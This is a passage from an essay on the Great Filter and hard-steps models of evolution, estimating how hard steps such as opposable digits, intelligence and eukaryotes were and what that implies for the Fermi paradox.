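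Chameleons are a borderline case because no single digit acts as a thumb. *Hand/foot splitting and the 're-evolution' of mesopodial skeletal elements* describes their divided hands and feet as a new structure for grasping among branches. *The use of clamping grips and friction pads by tree frogs* explains that tree frogs also clamp their digits around twigs. *Tree frog attachment* reports that some can pinch an object between their fingertips as well as clamp it against the palm.

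A pterosaur is a recent addition to the animals known to have had opposable thumbs. It lived in a forest in what is now north-eastern China 160 million years ago and had a wingspan of about 85 centimetres. Rock partly covered its tiny fingers, so researchers used X-ray scans to see how the thumb met the other bones. University of Birmingham's *New Jurassic flying reptile reveals the oldest opposed thumb* (2021) reports that it probably climbed trees, unlike the other pterosaurs from the same forest that the team compared it with.

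### From a count to a filter strength

Without the panda, the table has six groups. If each evolved its grip independently, there were six origins in 350 million years, or about one every 60 million years. At that rate, the chance that no opposable digit would evolve in that time is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. The step would have a strength of 0.001 orders of magnitude.

This first estimate ignores Shulman and Bostrom's rule. If observers need thumbs, primates have to come out of the count, which leaves five. (If observers can manage without thumbs, the primate origin is legitimate evidence, but then the thumb isn't part of the filter anyway.)

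The five may not all be independent. Opossums and koalas are both marsupials, and Kümmell and Frey note that early marsupials already had grasping feet. The shared history could go back much further. From 78 fossils of early mammals and their extinct relatives, Kümmell and Frey concluded that an opposable first digit was present in most therapsids other than mammals. Therapsids are the group from which mammals arose. They may have used their grip to hold prey still while biting, which would have protected their thin fangs from breaking. If mammals kept some of this ability, the grips of primates and marsupials could have a common origin in therapsids.

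Such an early origin is hard to reconcile with the University of Birmingham's description of the pterosaur's thumb as the oldest known, since many of these therapsids lived around 100 million years earlier. But the pterosaur's thumbs were preserved in an opposed position, whereas Kümmell and Frey mostly inferred movement from the shapes of joints that had lost their cartilage.

Living animals give some support to separate origins. *Powerful or non-powerful?* (Montañez-Rivera, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) examined the big toes of 13 small climbing mammals. The primates and marsupials both had toes suited to a strong grip. In marsupials, a tilted joint holds the toe away from the others. The joint faces forward in the primates, and the muscle that pulls the toe inward usually has two parts, rather than one as in marsupials. Separate evolution would produce these differences, although lineages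 can also diverge after inheriting a simpler version of the same grip.

*Suminia*, a small plant-eating therapsid that lived in what is now Russia about 260 million years ago, may be an older case. Its first digit stood apart from the others on both hands and feet. *Bone microstructure of the basal anomodont Suminia getmanovi supports its arboreal lifestyle* (Nieke, Fröbisch and Canoville, 2025) reports that its limb bones had much thinner walls than those of its close relatives, as expected in a climbing animal. Its grip could have evolved separately or be another inheritance from early therapsids.

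A strict count therefore gives three origins: chameleons, tree frogs and the pterosaur. The next table shows that the choice of count matters little. It uses a log-uniform prior for the expected wait and gives a planet 1.35 billion years to produce an opposable digit: the 0.35 billion years land animals have already had, plus a cautious one billion still to come. With k origins in a time τ, the chance of getting none in a window of length W is (τ/(τ + W))ᵏ.

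| Origins outside our ancestry | Time per origin (Ga) | Expected wait is 95% likely to be below (Ga) | Chance of no opposable digit in 1.35 Ga | Filter strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.04% | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.9% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 6.8 | 21% | 0.1 |

Even if only one of these origins is independent, the opposable digit contributes about 0.1 of the more than 20 orders of magnitude that the filter may need. The true number of origins is probably higher than three, because most extinct species left no fossils and small hands rarely survive intact.

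### What the estimate takes for granted

The figure applies only to a planet that already has animals with limbs and digits. All four-limbed animals inherited their limbs from the same fish-like ancestors, so we can't infer from the count how hard it was to evolve limbs. If evolving limbs had a strength of 5, a planet would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of evolving thumbs by this route, however easily thumbs followed.

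Eyes show the same problem at the level of genes. They have evolved in many separate lineages, and those of humans, octopuses and fruit flies are very different. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that all of these animals use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share control genes such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. The many origins show that eyes are easy to evolve once these genes exist, but not how hard it was to evolve the genes. Frogs, chameleons and pterosaurs likewise evolved their grips from the same inherited bones and muscles, under the control of genes older than any of these animals.

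The animals also had a reason to grasp, since all the species in the count climbed or had ancestors that probably did. *Morphometric and ecological correlates of phalangeal elongation in extant arboreal mammals* reports that climbing probably evolved independently in many mammal lineages, and that researchers have linked longer finger bones to a better grip on branches. On a planet with nothing like trees, opposable digits might be much rarer.

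The rate also depends on how many lineages could evolve the trait. All of Earth's land vertebrates together produced one origin every 60 million years. If a planet had only a hundredth as many lineages, and each evolved opposable digits at the same rate as a lineage on Earth, the expected wait would be about 6 billion years. The chance of an opposable digit evolving in 1.35 billion years would then be about 20%, which is a strength of 0.7. That is still small, but several thousand times the strength in the top row of the table.

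### Choosing a different target

The number of times a trait evolved depends on how narrowly people define it. Montañez-Rivera and colleagues found that the grip of the big toe varies along a continuous range. The rodents and the tree shrew in their sample had weaker toe muscles than the primates and most of the marsupials, but can also hold on to branches. Counting these animals would raise the total, and requiring a primate-like grip would lower it.

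Many more animals have grasping hands than have opposable thumbs. Fontanarrosa and Abdala (2016), in *Bone indicators of grasping hands in lizards*, list reports of grasping in at least six lizard lineages, including chameleons. They measured the hand bones of 278 lizards and found at least two combinations of bones that make grasping possible and that evolved separately. Geckos have one, while anoles and some South American lizards have the other. However, skilled use of the hands is so widespread among amphibians, reptiles and mammals that Fontanarrosa and Abdala think the first four-limbed animals could probably already grasp. If so, some of these lizard lineages may have improved an ability they inherited, and our ancestors would have inherited the basic ability too.

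The narrowest target is the precise human grip. No lineage outside our ancestry has evolved the ability to pinch and turn small objects as well as humans can. The count of other origins is therefore zero, which sets no upper limit on how hard this grip is to evolve.

Comparisons among primates suggest that this refinement was not a separate piece of luck. In *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) compared thumb length with brain size in 95 living and extinct primates, allowing for how closely the species are related. They measured the thumb relative to the index finger, using the bones inside the palm. Primates with larger brains tend to have relatively longer thumbs. If two species' index finger bones are equally long, the one with twice the brain size tends to have a thumb bone about 8 or 9% longer. The pattern remains when humans and their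 extinct relatives are left out.

Humans have unusually long thumbs for primates, as do all but one of the extinct human relatives that Baker and colleagues studied. When they accounted for brain size, only *Australopithecus sediba* still had an unusually long thumb. The human thumb is about as long as expected for a primate with our fingers and brain size.

If large brains and dexterous hands evolved together, an estimate of the filter that includes the full difficulty of each counts part of the same obstacle twice. The study can't show which came first or whether one caused the other. In a smaller sample of 49 species, thumb length was related to the size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but not to the size of the cerebellum, which helps control fine movement. Baker and colleagues had expected a link with both.

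### Does technology need a thumb?

Baker and colleagues also compared 28 primate species observed using tools with species that have not been. The tool users did not have longer thumbs, even when they counted only species that make or modify their tools. Capuchin monkeys can hold small objects precisely although their thumbs are only pseudo-opposable.

All these animals have grasping hands, so comparing them can't show whether tool use requires hands. Crows have no hands but still make tools. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects. Elephants use tools with their trunks, and octopuses handle objects with their arms. Shulman and Bostrom note that most of the intelligent animals they discuss can manipulate things well enough to use tools,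 with whales and dolphins as the possible exception.

If any organ that can hold and move objects is enough, limbs with digits aren't necessary either. Trunks, beaks, octopus arms and crabs' claws are very different structures, and several evolved in lineages distant from ours. The strength of this broader step must be close to zero on any planet with a rich variety of animals.

None of these animals has built anything like a furnace, so nobody knows whether a beak or a trunk could support an industrial civilisation. A crow has to hold its tool in the beak it eats with, and an octopus would have trouble lighting a fire underwater. The thumb may make advanced technology easier without being essential to it. Even if it is essential, it adds very little to the filter, because opposable digits evolve easily.

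### Bodies of many cells

Multicellularity is on Hanson's list of possible filter steps, but it has one of the best-established base rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite 40 or more origins. If one led to animals and the others all happened in the 1.8 billion years since the first known eukaryotes, those others average about one every 46 million years. At that rate, a planet like Earth would almost certainly have produced multicellular organisms once eukaryotes existed.

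Many of these organisms are simple chains or clumps. Large bodies with specialised tissues evolved less often, but still more than once, in animals, land plants and brown seaweeds such as kelp. Of these, only animals have muscles and nerves. Counting origins of "an animal that can think" instead of "many cells" therefore reduces the total from more than 40 to one, which is in our own ancestry.

### Intelligence outside the human line

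After the first nervous systems, the number of independent origins rises again. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can learn, communicate by sight and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and our last common ancestor with elephants about 100 million years ago. Elephants have a sense of number, and some appear to recognise themselves in mirrors.

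Memory, flexible learning and tool use all evolved outside our lineage, in animals such as octopuses and crows. Before learning about these animals, someone might reasonably have suspected that one of these abilities was a major barrier to intelligence. Ruling out these barriers lowers the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve.

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong uses octopuses and dolphins to make an argument about the Great Filter, leaving out the great apes because they are too closely related to us. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs, so the increase from its intelligence to a dolphin's happened outside our ancestry. Armstrong assumes that this mammal was less intelligent than a modern octopus. If so, the range of intelligence between the octopus and the worm-like ancestor we share with it overlaps with the range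 between the early mammal and the dolphin. Together they cover everything from the simplest brains to those of dolphins, so each increase in intelligence along the way has evolved at least once outside our ancestry.

Armstrong concludes that the main part of the filter is unlikely to lie in this range, and guesses that it came before the first central nervous system. The calculation used for thumbs supports him. If we treat the whole increase from worm to octopus as one step, with a single origin outside our ancestry in 0.56 billion years, a planet with another billion years to spare would have about a 74% chance of passing it, which is a strength of 0.13.

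The argument depends on ranking very different minds on a single scale. An octopus may solve some problems as well as an early mammal could, but its brain might be a poor starting point for anything more advanced. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess although their methods don't easily extend to other tasks. If the vertebrate brain was unusual because it could support much greater intelligence, octopuses don't show how easily such a brain evolves. Dolphins, elephants and crows don't show this either, because they inherited their basic brain plan from the same early vertebrates as we did.

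Comparing these lineages also can't reveal luck that they all shared. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so the first neurons could have been extremely improbable even though every clever animal on Earth has them. Armstrong's conclusion allows for this by placing the likely filter earlier. But the lineages also share a planet, and an unusually favourable one could make the later increases in intelligence look easy.

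No other lineage has independently evolved human-level intelligence or human language. If the remaining steps from other animals' abilities to human intelligence were easy, one might expect several species to have taken them by now. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and caused many extinctions, including, in their account, those of all the other hominids. Observers would then usually find no other species as intelligent as themselves on their planet, even if their kind of intelligence evolved easily.

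## Steps known only once, and the case that a changing planet set the pace

Eukaryotes and human-level technology are each known to have originated only once, in our own lineage, so counting origins puts no upper limit on how hard these steps were. The only further evidence is that nobody has found a second origin of either.

The single known origin of eukaryotes is strong evidence that the step was difficult only if a second lineage could have established itself beside the first, survived, and left traces that biologists would recognise. The oldest widely accepted fossils of eukaryotes are about 1.8 billion years old. On that assumption, if eukaryotes arose once every 100 million years on average, about 18 more lineages should have appeared since then, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 66 million.

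### The merger behind complex cells

Every animal, plant and fungus descends from a merger of two microbes. One was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but differs in much of its chemistry. The other was a bacterium that came to live inside the archaeon. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food in most eukaryotic cells.

One reason to think the merger was improbable is that it seems circular. A cell that swallows other cells needs a flexible internal skeleton and a system of moving membranes. On one influential view, a cell can't get enough energy for these without mitochondria. If so, the host had to take in the ancestor of mitochondria before it had the means to swallow other cells.

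Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, used a molecular clock to work out the order of events. When a gene duplicates, one copy can take on a new function, so the date of the duplication helps estimate when a feature of the cell developed. They dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria.

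The host's line split from its nearest known relatives about 3 billion years ago. It then gradually acquired an elaborate cell skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus. The merger happened about 2.2 billion years ago, after about 85% of the duplications in the archaeal genes had occurred. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived 1.67 to 1.80 billion years ago.

If these dates are right, the host was already complex when it took in the bacterium, which breaks the circle. Kay and colleagues can't say whether the host swallowed the bacterium, because the host's digestive compartments developed at about the same time. Eukaryotes also took more than a billion years to develop, and selection could have favoured many of the changes separately. Any one of those changes could still have been a hard step, but a single, extremely unlikely event is no longer the obvious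 explanation for eukaryotes.

Archaea and bacteria build their membranes from unrelated lipids, and it is still unclear why eukaryotes use the bacterial kind if their host cell was an archaeon. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* describes two possible explanations. Either the archaeal host changed its membrane chemistry, or a bacterium first engulfed the archaeon and the combined cell acquired mitochondria later. The second explanation requires two mergers, which would raise the strength from 3 to 6 if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance.

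Biologists also disagree about whether the merger mattered. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* replies to the biologist Michael Lynch, who doubts that mitochondria had any evolutionary significance. It points out that nobody has seen the bacterium *E. coli* turn into yeast in 75,000 generations of growth. This is weak evidence, because the trial is tiny compared with billions of years in an ocean. If Lynch is right, complex cells could have evolved without the merger, so the merger would add nothing to the filter, however improbable it was.

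### Was human intelligence a fluke?

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr considered eyes "not at all improbable" because they had evolved perhaps 40 times. By the same reasoning, he argued in the 1990s that intelligence was improbable, because only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth has built a civilisation. Lineweaver argues similarly from the many lineages and isolated continents that produced nothing like humans.

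But the rate per species doesn't show how likely a planet is to produce a civilisation. If each species has a 1 in 50 billion chance, a planet with 50 billion species has a 63% chance of producing at least one civilisation. If each species' chance is a billion times smaller, the planet's chance falls to about 1 in a billion. Observers on either kind of planet would most likely count one success, as Mayr did.

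Sagan replied to Mayr that evolution need not repeat the human route, since many unlikely routes can add up. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if all the routes have the same small chance:

strength of the step ≈ strength of one route − log₁₀(number of routes)

The formula holds as long as the answer is well above zero. If the human route has a strength of 6, a thousand routes like it reduce the step's strength to 3, and a million make success more likely than not. If the human route has a strength of 20, a million routes only reduce it to 14. So Sagan's reply is correct in principle, but nobody knows how to count the routes. Crows and octopuses suggest that several routes go part of the way.

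Body size was probably not the obstacle. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall point out that animals large enough to have human-sized brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years. It is also hard to identify a mental ability that other animals lacked. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* cites a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals. The paper also suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, such as the Neanderthals, before our species took over, though such close relatives hardly count as separate origins.

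Prokopenko and colleagues offer a reason why the last stretch might be harder than it looks. They argue that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, and that language has the same circularity as the code. Carter's first suggestions, in 1983, were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

They call such a transition an "algorithmic bottleneck" if it needs three things together: symbols that stand for something else, machinery that turns the symbols into action, and a loop in which the symbols help to build or maintain that machinery. If a code C specifies its interpreter, I = f(C), and the interpreter helps reproduce the code, C = g(I), then the system is stable only when both hold:

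C = g(f(C))

Prokopenko and colleagues model the approach to this point as a game in which senders and receivers gain only if they share a convention. A population can move towards agreement and then away again, like a ball that rolls into the middle of a saddle but falls off the side unless its aim is perfect. Honeybees have got part of the way. They dance to tell other bees where food is, but they can't put one message inside another, and the dance leaves no lasting record.

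This is a conjecture with no probability attached. Estimating one would require knowing how narrow the safe path is, and nobody has measured that. The argument does suggest that a stable network of RNA catalysts that never made proteins could be a dead end, and such a dead end would weaken what we can infer from the code's early date. Language seems less vulnerable to this problem, because one species getting stuck doesn't stop another from evolving it.

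### How an easy step can look unique

Rival lineages may have died out and left no trace. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 23 innovations that seemed unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports that he attributed this to the difficulty of telling unique from repeated evolution over such long periods. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he expected photosynthesis, seeds, bones and even language to reappear if evolution started again, though at different times and in different forms.

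Vermeij supported this by looking at lineages that had evolved a repeated trait fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some sea snails use to attack prey. Among those with a fossil record, half to three-quarters contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily disappear.

The photosynthetic amoeba *Paulinella* shows that a step that seems unique may have happened more than once. Plants and most algae inherited their light-gathering structures from a single capture of a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded that capture as the only one. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors captured a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species descended from this second capture are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised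 them as a second case.

Lost evidence is a poor explanation for recent innovations such as language, and it may not fully explain the old ones either. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* describes a 2026 study in which Vermeij and Tracy Thomson traced 96 unique traits through the history of molluscs. Of these, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years, or about one every 2 million years. The other 50 appeared over the next 444 million years, or about one every 9 million, with smaller peaks after mass extinctions. This may be because new designs succeed more often when they have few established species to compete with.

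The first lineage to succeed may shut out later ones, because a newcomer would have to compete with rivals already improved by millions of years of evolution. The ability to use light for energy evolved twice in bacteria, once with the pigment retinal and once with chlorophyll. Neither system could drive out the other, because one makes better use of scarce light and the other of scarce protein. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that together they prevented a third from becoming established, and that the origins of life and of eukaryotes may look unique for the same reason.

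An evolutionary step can also remove the conditions that made it possible. The first life arose when the air had no oxygen. Its descendants added oxygen to the air, which would probably destroy the chemistry that a second origin of life needs.

It is open to dispute how far these explanations apply to eukaryotes. Two biologists who thought that several near-eukaryotic lineages might have existed still called it "ecologically naive" to assume that ours drove the others to extinction. But even a modest chance that rival lineages were lost or blocked changes the calculation. Assuming the same average of one origin every 100 million years, the chance of seeing no second eukaryotic lineage would rise from 1 in 66 million to 17% if nine out of ten new lineages vanished without trace.

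More generally, suppose an easy step has a probability q of looking unique. If a step looks unique, that favours the view that it was hard by at most 1/q to 1. If q is 10%, the odds shift by at most a factor of ten, whether the hard step's expected wait is 100 billion years or a billion times longer. We therefore can't tell from uniqueness how hard a step was. Lost and blocked rivals aren't evidence that it was easy either, since they only explain why a second origin might be missing.

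### Steps that waited for the planet

In 2025, the geobiologists Daniel Mills and Jennifer Macalady and the astronomers Adam Frank and Jason Wright published *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which uses these explanations to build a rival to Carter's model. It proposes that there may be no hard steps, and that humans came late because Earth took billions of years to become habitable for them.

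Carter's two criteria for a hard step were that it be necessary and improbable. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler added that it must have happened only once and must depend on many genes. A trait that depends on many genes should leave signs in a lineage that later lost it, which would guard against mistaking a trait that arose many times but survives in one lineage for one that arose only once. Mills and colleagues reply that this doesn't help if the whole lineage died out. After Barrow and Tipler, Hanson and Watson added the criterion that hard steps be roughly evenly spaced in time.

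Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps and chose the five most popular candidates. The average gap between these steps is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this fits Carter's model well, but they object that the case for calling the steps improbable depends mainly on their being unique. Even the uniqueness of animals is doubtful, since at least four other living lineages have complex multicellular bodies, although animals are the only such lineage with cells that can swallow others.

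They then ask what each step needed from the planet. The table gives oxygen as a percentage of its present level in the air.

| Candidate step | Lists that include it (of 8) | What it may have waited for | When Earth provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 8 | Liquid water and an end to sterilising impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 Ga ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 | Seas cooler than about 70°C, or more land and fresh water | Uncertain |
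| Eukaryotes | 6 | 0.001 to 0.4% oxygen | By about 2.2 Ga ago |
| Animals | 4 | 0.1 to 1% oxygen | Disputed, but not before about 2.2 Ga ago |
| Humans | 8 | 53 to 59% oxygen | Reliably from about 0.4 Ga ago |

The estimate of the minimum oxygen humans need comes from the highest permanent settlements on mountains. An industrial civilisation needs more, because open fires require about 88% of today's oxygen level. The air has therefore been fit for people like us for only about the last 9% of Earth's history.

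For this explanation to replace hard steps, the rise of oxygen must itself have been likely. Mills and colleagues argue that it was likely once photosynthesis had evolved. If photosynthesis began shortly before the Great Oxidation Event, its oxygen overwhelmed the gases that consumed it within about 100,000 years. If it began hundreds of millions of years earlier, oxygen may not have built up until volcanoes and the crust changed as Earth's interior cooled. Some models produce the later rises in oxygen through the ordinary cycling of chemicals, without any special trigger.

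They do not claim to have refuted Carter. They concede that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, the filter would contain "geologic hard steps" instead of biological ones. A planet's mass, composition or orbit could also determine at the start whether oxygen ever builds up, which would make the rise of oxygen a try-once step.

### Does this remove Carter's coincidence?

A slowly changing planet explains why humans did not appear early, but not why the changes took about as long as the Sun will keep Earth habitable. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues insist, any rival to Carter's model must also explain why earlier steps happened late. A single slow rise in oxygen that crosses several thresholds can delay eukaryotes, animals and humans, so their late dates are not three separate coincidences, but it doesn't explain when life or photosynthesis appeared.

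The remaining coincidence is smaller than Carter's. Planets where oxygen takes longer than the habitable window have no observers like us, so only shorter times count. If the time is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 100 million years and a window of 5.4 billion, the chance that it takes up more than a third of the window, as it did on Earth, is about 28%. If the range starts at a million years instead, the chance is 13%.

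With three hard steps, observers would arrive after the first third of the window 96% of the time. Our late arrival therefore favours three hard steps over a slow planet by only about 3.5 to 1 in the first case and 7.5 to 1 in the second. A good geological argument for a slow rise would outweigh these odds. But Mills and colleagues say it is unclear whether Earth's pace was fast, typical or slow, so we don't yet have such an argument.

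Their model also predicts that steps came fairly soon after conditions allowed, and the merger that produced eukaryotes is the best example. Kay and colleagues date the Great Oxidation Event to between 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago and the merger to about 2.2 billion years ago. If oxygen made the merger possible at the start of that period and Earth has another billion years left, the merger happened 0.23 billion years into a 3.43-billion-year window. A single hard step would come that early about 7% of the time, or 13% if another hard step had to follow.

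That favours an easy merger by up to 15 to 1 or 8 to 1, if the dates are right. Other studies date the split between the mitochondrial line and its nearest bacterial relatives to between 2.7 and 0.91 billion years ago. At the younger end of that range, the merger would have come long after the oxygen.

The case that a changing planet set the pace is less clear for animals. Some estimates suggest that the air contained enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. Others put the oxygen level near or below the minimum until shortly before then. A little oxygen might also have held back large bodies. In an experiment with yeast that grows in clusters, the clusters became much larger with no oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. Animals' single-celled ancestors may not have behaved like yeast, though,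 because they probably had beating hairs that could stir the water and bring in more oxygen.

If the air became suitable 0.4 billion years ago, the timing of humans is almost no help in estimating how long intelligence should take to evolve. With one billion years remaining, our arrival date is only about 1.3 times as likely under the best-fitting short wait as under an endlessly long one. With 1.86 billion years remaining, it is about twice as likely. Our late arrival is therefore no longer good evidence that intelligence was hard to evolve, as in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' version with late oxygen, but extremely long waits remain possible.

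### What telescopes could show

Mills and colleagues propose that biologists test whether the supposedly unique steps really were unique, and whether the first success prevented later ones. They propose that geologists work out the temperature, oxygen, salinity and nutrients each step needed, and when Earth first provided them. As a further test, they suggest using telescopes to search rocky planets around other stars for the gases that living things release.

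| If this is true | Astronomers should find |
|---|---|
| Life is a hard step | Few Earth-like planets with signs of life |
| Life is easy, but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard | Many living planets without oxygen and few with it |
| None of the steps is hard | Living planets with no oxygen, some oxygen and abundant oxygen, perhaps depending on their age |
| Nothing on the way to technology is hard either | Signs of technology on many planets that are old enough |

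The first three predictions would test the early steps much better than the later ones. The microbes that first released oxygen on Earth were bacteria, so a planet could have oxygen in its air without eukaryotes, animals or intelligent life. Finding many planets with oxygen would greatly reduce the likely strength of the origin of life and of photosynthesis as filters, but would barely change the estimates for the merger and human intelligence.

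### Catastrophes and hidden hard steps

Mills and colleagues argue that evenly spaced events need not be hard steps. The catastrophe model of Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall leads to the opposite warning, that hard steps need not be evenly spaced if disasters can undo them. If λ is the rate of the next step and μ the rate of disasters, the average wait on planets where the step comes before the next disaster is roughly

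1 / (λ + μ)

When disasters are far more frequent than the step, successful steps take about 1/μ on average, where μ is the rate of disasters, however hard the steps are. With 100 disasters in 5.4 billion years, that average is about 50 million years.

In one version, life becomes more vulnerable to disasters as it becomes more complex. A disaster that wipes out every large-brained lineage may spare other land vertebrates, and one that kills all land vertebrates may spare simpler life in the sea. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall assume up to 100 disasters per planetary lifetime for the last of six hard steps, a third as many for the fifth and a ninth as many for the fourth. At the highest rates, the fourth, fifth and sixth steps would take roughly 370, 150 and 50 million years on average in a window of 5.4 billion years.

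This resembles the quickening pace of Earth's recent history. Complex animals appeared less than 550 million years ago, vertebrates on land less than 350 million, much larger brains less than 10 million, and language less than 1 million. The ordinary hard-step model allows at most one or two hard steps among them. If life became more vulnerable to disasters over time, there could be more, and each would strengthen the filter. If the last step has an expected wait of a thousand planetary lifetimes and disasters occur 100 times per lifetime, the chance that it happens before the next disaster is 1 in 100,000.

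Nobody has shown that disasters threatened large-brained animals this often. Even if they did, we might not see it in our own ancestry, because observers can only descend from lineages that escaped them.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also tested whether disasters could explain our late arrival without any hard steps. On this view, gamma-ray bursts (flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars) held life back across the galaxy until the bursts became rarer. The test used five easy steps, which would have a 97% chance of finishing within Earth's lifetime if uninterrupted. In this test, steps that disasters could not affect happened early.

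That doesn't match Earth's history. Gamma-ray bursts mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotes took over a billion years to appear and complex animals took about another billion. The fossil record also doesn't show land animals repeatedly evolving larger brains until a disaster stopped them. Disasters could have shortened the time between hard steps, but they don't explain Earth's history well without hard steps.

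## Adding up the steps and testing the sum against a silent sky

We know far more about some steps towards a spreading civilisation than about others. Opposable digits add at most about 0.1 orders of magnitude to the Great Filter, whereas the origin of life might add nothing or nearly 50. When we add such estimates, most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the vaguest one. If one step's strength has a standard deviation of 20 orders of magnitude and five others have 2 each, the standard deviation of the sum is 20.5. Most published calculations multiply a single best guess for each step, which hides this uncertainty.

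### Best guesses and ranges

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows the effect with an invented example. The chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

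If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the factors, and repeat this many times, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up, and the median galaxy has an expected number of only about 9. A few low draws can leave a galaxy empty. For example, if three of the nine factors are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.1.

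The real calculation uses the Drake equation, named after the astronomer Frank Drake. The equation multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect now.

| Factor | Range used |
|---|---|
| New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life begins | Median rate of one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
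| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that are detectable now, using a log-uniform prior for every factor except the origin of life. The mean of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The paper treats the 52% probability that N is below 1 as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and the 38% probability that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ as the chance that we are alone in the observable universe. "Alone" means that no other civilisation is detectable now, though some may have existed and died out.

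They also tried a method that relies less on their own judgement, repeatedly picking a published value for each factor at random and multiplying the values together. This gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Published estimates of N itself range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

### How much depends on the origin of life

One factor in the table accounts for most of the result. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the two probabilities fell only to 41% and 32%.

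They chose a wide range because the rate depends on quantities nobody has measured. The volume of suitable chemicals on a young planet is uncertain by 20 or more orders of magnitude, and the time available by about 3. The speed of a random chemical search is even more uncertain. They put the total uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more, which is four times their standard deviation.

The next table keeps their other inputs and narrows only this range. The first row gives the published figures, and the others are approximate recalculations.

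| Standard deviation for the origin of life (orders of magnitude) | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 38% |
| 25 | 50% | 30% |
| 12.5 | 45% | 15% |
| 5 | 33% | 1% |

Published models of the origin of life span about 100 orders of magnitude, and the estimates based on the small RNA-copying molecule QT45 span about 50. If those spans also cover four standard deviations, the middle two rows of the table apply. In those rows, an empty galaxy is still unsurprising, but an otherwise empty observable universe is less likely than not. The median of one origin per habitable planet is a generous guess, and a lower median would raise every figure in the table.

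### Civilisations that miss each other

The radio sky can also be quiet even if life is common. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model planets that move at random through four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilisation can send and receive signals. Planets can also fall back to earlier stages. We have been listening for 65 years, so we could have heard from a planet 300 light years away only if it was in its Space Age at some point about 300 to 365 years ago. The model includes only the roughly two million stars within 500 light years.

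In the first scenario, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet. Life takes 500 million years to begin, intelligence takes another 4 billion, and the Space Age takes another million. A Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average. The chance that we would have heard from someone is 23%. If signals carry only 100 light years, that chance falls to 0.2%.

They then ran 100,000 random combinations of inputs for each assumption about how common habitable planets are. The average waits for life and for intelligence each ranged from a million to 10 billion years, and Space Ages lasted 10 to 10,000 years. The figures below are upper limits on the median chance of contact.

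| Stars with a habitable planet | All combinations | Combinations with a timeline like Earth's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 42% | 5.4% |
| 10 to 60% | 21% | 3.4% |

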